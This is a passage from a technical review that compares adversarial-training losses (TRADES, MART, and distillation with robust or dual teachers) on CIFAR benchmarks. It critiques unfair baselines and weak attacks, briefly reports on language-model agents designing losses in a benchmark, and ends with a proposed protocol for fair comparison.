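The choice of teacher changed the average by ten points, and the choice of method changed it by four to six. The low-entropy teacher is more robust, at 66.10% under AutoAttack compared with about 57% for the other teacher. Early stopping would recover some of the lost robustness, because students of the low-entropy teacher fell by 7.2 points on average after their best epoch. If that drop refers to PGD-20, the gap between the two teachers' students under PGD-20 would shrink from 12.5 points to about 6.

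IAD's weighting doesn't help here. It gives the teacher less weight when the teacher assigns the true class a low probability, but the damage comes from overconfident teachers. With the high-entropy teacher, IAD performed worst of the five methods.

Lee and Chung used these results to derive a rule for choosing a teacher. They train a network of the same kind as the student with standard adversarial training and collect the training images it misclassifies under attack at its best epoch. They then pick the teacher with the highest average entropy on those attacked images. Across a collection of public models, the student's robustness correlated strongly with this entropy but negatively with the teacher's own robustness. The rule makes sense only among teachers that are already robust, since a network that outputs equal probabilities for everything has the highest possible entropy. Entropy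 may also reflect something else about how the teachers were trained. The high-entropy teacher comes from a method that trains on soft labels, so its uncertainty is partly by design.

Distillation research, including Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, has usually used the same family of high-entropy teachers. The published gains therefore show what these losses achieve with a favourable teacher.

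### One teacher for accuracy, one for robustness

A robust teacher makes more mistakes on clean images than an ordinary network does, and the student inherits some of them. Several methods therefore use two teachers. B-MTARD, by Zhao, Wang and Wei (2024), matches the student's clean output to an ordinary teacher and its perturbed output to a robust one:

$$w_{\text{nat}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),T_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)+w_{\text{adv}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),T_{\text{rob}}(x')\big).$$

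It adjusts the two weights during training so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar speed. It also adjusts each teacher's temperature in small steps, raising it when the teacher's entropy is below the student's and lowering it when the entropy is above. Softening an overconfident robust teacher's predictions might reduce the overfitting described above, but that is a conjecture.

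Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation Through Dual Teachers*, added an ordinary teacher to an earlier method, information bottleneck distillation (IBD). The information bottleneck is the principle that a network should keep what its input reveals about the label and discard the rest. IBD approximates it with a cross-entropy on the teacher's soft labels plus a penalty on the squared difference between the student's and teacher's internal features. Learned weights determine which layers to compare.

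The first version, double distillation, takes soft labels for clean images from the ordinary teacher and everything else from the robust one. The second, joint distillation, also matches the student's features on clean images to those of the ordinary teacher. Both give the adversarial images 90% of the weight in the soft-label terms. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a PreActResNet-18 student.

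| Method | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% |
| RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% |
| B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% |
| IBD | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

B-MTARD gains 6.1 points of natural accuracy over RSLAD but loses 6.4 under AutoAttack, so it gives up robustness for natural accuracy without improving the trade-off. It trails RSLAD by only 3.8 points under PGD, which understates the loss of robustness. Joint distillation improves on IBD by 0.4 points on clean images and by 0.1 under attack, and the 0.1 gain is well within the sampling error on 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, joint distillation gains 1.2 points of natural accuracy and loses 0.25 under attack. It takes about 1.5 times as long to train as IBD.

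Takahashi and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of natural and robust accuracy, and joint distillation comes first with 64.16. They print 62.91 for RSLAD, but its natural and robust accuracies give 63.67, so the lead is 0.5 points instead of 1.25.

The second teacher helps less as the student shrinks. With a one-million-parameter student, joint distillation reached 43.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, below IBD's 44.29%, though it kept a 0.7-point lead on clean images. When the group added B-MTARD's balancing to joint distillation, accuracy on clean images rose from 84.02% to 86.77%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.89% to 47.14%.

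## How the losses compare under the same training and the same attacks

TRADES beats standard adversarial training by about one point when both networks are trained the same way and tested with attacks stronger than PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues reported a lead of 9.6 points when they introduced TRADES, but the two networks came from different groups with different training code, and they were tested with PGD-20, a fairly weak attack.

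### One recipe, three losses

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues compared standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each. Every run lasted 200 epochs, with batches of 128 images and a weight decay of 0.0005. From each run, they kept the weights with the highest accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 images held out from training and testing. They then repeated the comparison with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, adjusting the batch size and training length.

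The final test combined three gradient attacks. Two were AutoPGD runs of 100 steps with five restarts, one on the cross-entropy and one on the DLR loss. The third was a multi-targeted attack on the logit margin, with 200 steps and ten restarts. On two published networks, the robust accuracy under this combination was within 0.06 points of that under full AutoAttack. Each pair of columns gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255.

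| Loss | Natural | Robust | Natural, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

The figures for standard training summarise ten runs, with a spread of 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 in natural accuracy (0.25 for both with extra images). The figures for TRADES and MART come from the better of two runs, chosen on the held-out images. With a spread of 0.23 points, picking the better of two runs raises the score by only about 0.13 points on average, so it can't explain a gain of 1.1 points.

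Without extra images, TRADES and MART are both about 1.1 points more robust than standard training, roughly five times the spread between runs. Their natural accuracy is lower, by 2.1 points for TRADES and 4.3 for MART. With extra images, TRADES is still one point more robust than standard training, but MART no longer is. MART's result without extra images may be slightly too high, because the test includes no query-based attack and MART tends to mask gradients.

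### Does early stopping erase the difference?

Rice, Wong and Kolter concluded in 2020 that standard adversarial training with early stopping matches TRADES. Gowal and colleagues disputed this later that year, because TRADES stayed ahead in their runs when both methods stopped early.

The WRN-34-10 results in the MART paper show how both conclusions can arise. Standard adversarial training and TRADES each gain more than three points of PGD-20 accuracy from early stopping. Standard adversarial training trails TRADES by half a point if only it stops early and by 3.7 points if both do, though PGD-20 probably exaggerates the larger gap.

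Network size also affects robustness. The network that Rice, Wong and Kolter released has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the released TRADES network has 53.08%, but the first is a WRN-34-20 and the second a WRN-34-10, which is half as wide. When Gowal's group trained both sizes with standard adversarial training, the wider one was 1.7 points more robust (52.91% against 51.18%). The similar scores of the two released networks are therefore compatible with a one-point advantage for TRADES at equal width.

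Early stopping helps with every loss and adds more robustness than any of the losses does, but the choice of loss still matters.

### Training choices that matter as much as the loss

The same study changed other parts of the recipe while keeping the standard loss. The table shows how each change affected robust accuracy relative to the 50.80% baseline, and includes the two alternative losses for comparison.

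| Change to the baseline | Effect on robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| No weight decay | −5.06 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule instead of a stepped one | −3.31 |
| Four attack steps in training instead of ten | −2.89 |
| 400 epochs instead of 200 | −0.64 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | +0.88 |
| **TRADES loss** | **+1.11** |
| **MART loss** | **+1.13** |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 |
| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.11 |
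| 500,000 extra images | +7.61 |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step by

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta,$$

where $\tau$ is close to one. The averaged copy is the one that faces the test. It takes almost no extra computation and stays near its peak robustness for about 25 epochs, so early stopping is less likely to miss the best moment.

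Gowal and colleagues conclude that averaging helps as much as TRADES. The comparison slightly favors averaging, because they tried nine values of $\tau$ but only one basic TRADES configuration. The group's best networks combine the two methods.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) found that papers proposing new losses often differed in these choices. They differed in weight decay, as well as in the attack's starting noise and the batch-normalisation mode discussed earlier. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the code of Rice, Wong and Kolter used 0.0005. A slightly different weight decay alone could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, over six times the gap that Gowal's group measured between standard training and TRADES. A paper that takes its baseline from one codebase and builds its new loss on another can therefore report a large gain that the loss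 did not cause.

Careful tuning doesn't remove these differences either. *Bag of Tricks* reached 54.39% with its best combination of settings on a WRN-34-20. Gowal's group reached 56.86% on the same architecture with TRADES, weight averaging and a smooth activation function.

### The attack is part of the loss

TRADES differs from standard adversarial training in both the loss it minimises and the quantity its attack maximises. Gowal and colleagues separated the two by training with each combination of loss and attack. In the table, "weak test" is PGD-40 on the logit margin, and "strong test" is the three-attack combination described above.

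| Training loss | Attack maximises | Natural | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Standard | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Standard | Logit margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | KL divergence (the usual version) | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Logit margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% |

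TRADES is ahead of standard training with every attack, so its advantage doesn't come from the KL attack. Replacing that attack with a cross-entropy one adds 0.85 points. This fits the earlier concern that a search for any change in the output can be wasted on changes that help the network. But the evidence is thin, because with extra images the KL attack was better by 0.47 points.

Of these six networks, the one given standard training with a margin attack ranks first under PGD-40, the weak test, but second to last in the strong one. PGD-40 alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing among them. With extra images, the drop between the two tests is 6.35 points.

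The group also varied the training budget while still testing at 8/255. Standard adversarial training improved to 51.81% when trained at 9.6/255, almost level with TRADES at 51.91% and with slightly higher natural accuracy. They read this as evidence that a larger budget can close the gap, but their appendix shows that TRADES also improves, reaching 52.80% when trained at 8.8/255. With each method at its best budget, the gap is still about one point. With extra images, a larger budget makes TRADES worse, and the gap between the best versions is 0.7 points.

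Natural accuracy is also noisy in these results. Standard training scored 82.13% on clean images with a budget of 8.8/255 and 83.60% with 9.6/255, although a larger budget should lower natural accuracy. The difference is about the size of the spread between runs, so a one-point gain in natural accuracy from a single run is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Why released networks are hard to rank

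Many comparisons between losses use the networks that the losses' inventors released. The table lists results for the main losses, and its last column gives the main obstacle to comparing each row with the others.

| Loss | Network | Customary attack | AutoAttack | Not like for like because |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | WRN-34-10 | 56.61% | 53.08% | Budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255 |
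| TRADES with self-training (RST) | WRN-28-10 | 63.10% | 59.53% | 500,000 extra images |
| MART | WRN-28-10 | 65.04% | 56.29% | 500,000 extra images |
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | 47.18% | 41.44% | Much narrower network |
| GAIRAT | WRN-34-10 | 67.27% | 46.41% | Retrained by Yang's group |
| Local linearity (LLR) | WRN-40-8 | 54.95% | 52.81% | Multi-targeted attack instead of AutoAttack, softplus activations |

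Under the usual attacks, GAIRAT ranks first and MART second. Under the stronger attacks, GAIRAT falls to fifth, and every method that beats TRADES was trained on extra images. Gowal's group gained 7.6 points by adding such images without changing the loss, so the table can't be used to rank methods trained with extra images against methods trained without them.

MART and RST are the closest to a fair comparison, since they share an architecture and the amount of extra data. The released RST network leads the released MART network by 3.2 points. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks with the TRADES and MART losses using their own recipe, TRADES led by only 1.2 points (59.45% against 58.25%). Their TRADES network scored almost the same as the released RST network, but their MART network scored two points higher than the released one. Most of the gap between the released networks therefore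 seems to come from how the MART network was trained, not from the loss.

Leaderboard gains also mix the effect of the loss with other changes. In 2020, Gowal's group took first place on the AutoAttack leaderboard with a WRN-70-16 trained with TRADES. Its robust accuracy was 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it, up from previous bests of 53.74% and 59.53%. The new entries also used a larger network, weight averaging and a different activation function. At equal network size, the improvement was about 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

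Later entries near the top of the rankings kept the structure of TRADES. The SCORE networks, which ranked among the best on RobustBench in 2022, were trained on a million generated images with a squared error in place of the KL divergence. A label loss plus a pairing term has done well in the rankings, but groups with the most computing power mostly start from the previous winning recipe, so another loss might do as well with the same resources.

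### Comparisons from 2026

Recent papers still use standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART as their main baselines. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, proposes a module that can be added to a network trained with any of the three. Its baseline results include a new comparison of TRADES and MART on a ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Loss | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
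|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.02% | 51.59% | 46.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 81.92% | 52.12% | 45.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 59.02% | 27.44% | 23.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 57.92% | 27.41% | 22.19% |

On CIFAR-10, MART leads TRADES by half a point under PGD-20 but trails it by 1.1 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the two tie under PGD-20, and TRADES leads by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. These attack results agree with earlier evidence that MART's advantage depends on weak attacks. TRADES also has higher natural accuracy on both datasets.

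The TRADES baseline is less stable than the comparisons built on it. Four studies trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Study | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues (2021) | 81.93% | 49.23% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) | 82.46% | 47.09% |
| *Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) | 84.02% | 46.98% |

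The most and least robust versions differ by 2.25 points, twice what Gowal's group gained by switching from standard training to TRADES. Different values of β could explain some of this gap, because a smaller β gives higher natural and lower robust accuracy. They can't explain all of it, because the network from Zi's group is more than two points better on clean images and 1.6 points better under attack than the 2026 network in the second row. A new loss that scores 48.5% would beat three of these baselines and lose to the fourth.

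AI agents have also tried to design better losses. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents 140 machine learning research tasks, one of which is to improve adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The agent may rewrite the training attack and the loss, but the network, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and final attacks stay fixed. The agent starts with working code for ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation.

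The agent using Qwen 3.6 Plus minimised

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+w\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+6w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),\qquad w=1-p_y(x').$$

In the worked example, $w$ is 0.60 and the loss is $0.357+0.550+0.749=1.656$. The last term is the ARoW pairing term at $\lambda=3$, so the loss is roughly ARoW plus a weighted label loss on the adversarial image, though the agent's code comments list the weighting as a novel contribution that generalises MART. Of the five agents tested on the task, this one did best on both CIFAR datasets and worst on MNIST.

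The GPT-5.4 agent's attack maximised the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logit margin. Its training loss weighted each image by

$$0.35+0.65\max\big(1-p_y(x),\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(-m)\big),$$

where $m$ is the logit margin on the clean image. The worked example has a weight of about 0.55. The weight never falls below 0.35, so easy images keep a real influence on training, which they lose under GAIRAT. The margin term in the attack is riskier, given how much masking Gowal's group saw when they trained with a margin attack. The benchmark measures robustness with a fixed set of white-box attacks, which might not expose it.

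We can't infer from the agents' ranking how TRADES, MART and adversarial weight perturbation compare. The benchmark's design is still useful for comparing them, because Lyu and colleagues accept a task only if every baseline reproduces its published performance in the shared code. Researchers could run the established losses in the same setup, with a stronger final test.

### Why one value of β is not enough

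*SORA* runs TRADES only at $\beta=6$, and many other papers also compare against a single setting. This can make a new loss look better than it is. Suppose a new loss gives a ResNet-18 83.4% natural accuracy and 49.9% accuracy under PGD-20. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, TRADES at $\beta=5$ had 81.72% and 50.64%. The new loss is 1.7 points better on clean images and 0.7 worse under attack, which a paper could present as a better trade-off.

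The same sweep gave 83.82% clean and 49.67% robust accuracy at $\beta=3$, and 82.90% and 50.25% at $\beta=4$. A straight line between those two points passes through the new loss's result, so setting $\beta$ to about 3.5 would give roughly the same network.

A single setting can also hurt the baseline, because $\beta=6$ constrains the network much less at smaller perturbation budgets and the best value may differ between datasets. *SORA* uses fixed settings because its aim is a method that works everywhere without tuning, and it gives the competing methods the best single configuration from earlier work. This is a fair test of how well the methods transfer to new datasets, but it doesn't show which loss is best when each has suitable settings.

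### What a fair protocol would include

A comparison should therefore plot natural accuracy against robust accuracy as each loss's setting varies. The setting is $\beta$ for TRADES and $\lambda$ for MART, and for standard adversarial training it can be the perturbation budget used in training. One loss is better than another if its curve lies above the other's over the range that matters. If the curves cross, which loss is better depends on how much natural accuracy the user is willing to give up.

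A fair comparison tunes the baselines as much as the new method, in the same code and with the same early stopping and weight averaging. The settings should be chosen by accuracy on held-out images under a strong attack. Choosing them by accuracy under PGD would have favoured margin-attack training in Gowal's experiments, and can also favour an unstable TRADES run.

Comparing the losses requires several seeds because the differences are small. Gowal's group measured a spread of 0.23 points, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 0.33 points. A gain of 0.3 points, typical of recent papers, is indistinguishable from noise in such a comparison. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about five runs of each method.

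AutoAttack should be the minimum test, and a new loss also needs an attack designed around its effect on the network. For a loss that flattens the logits, the attacker should rescale them, as Hitaj and colleagues did with GAIRAT. For a pairing term, more random restarts and a query-based attack are sensible additions, because the training attack may have stopped at misleading points. The baselines should face the same attacks.

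Testing three losses with five settings per loss and five seeds per setting requires training 75 networks. Gowal and colleagues needed an hour and a half to train a WRN-28-10 on 32 TPU cores, so at that rate training alone would take nearly five days. They trained more than 150 networks for their study, so a large laboratory could run the full protocol. A smaller group could run it on a ResNet-18 and then check only the best setting of each loss on a wide network.
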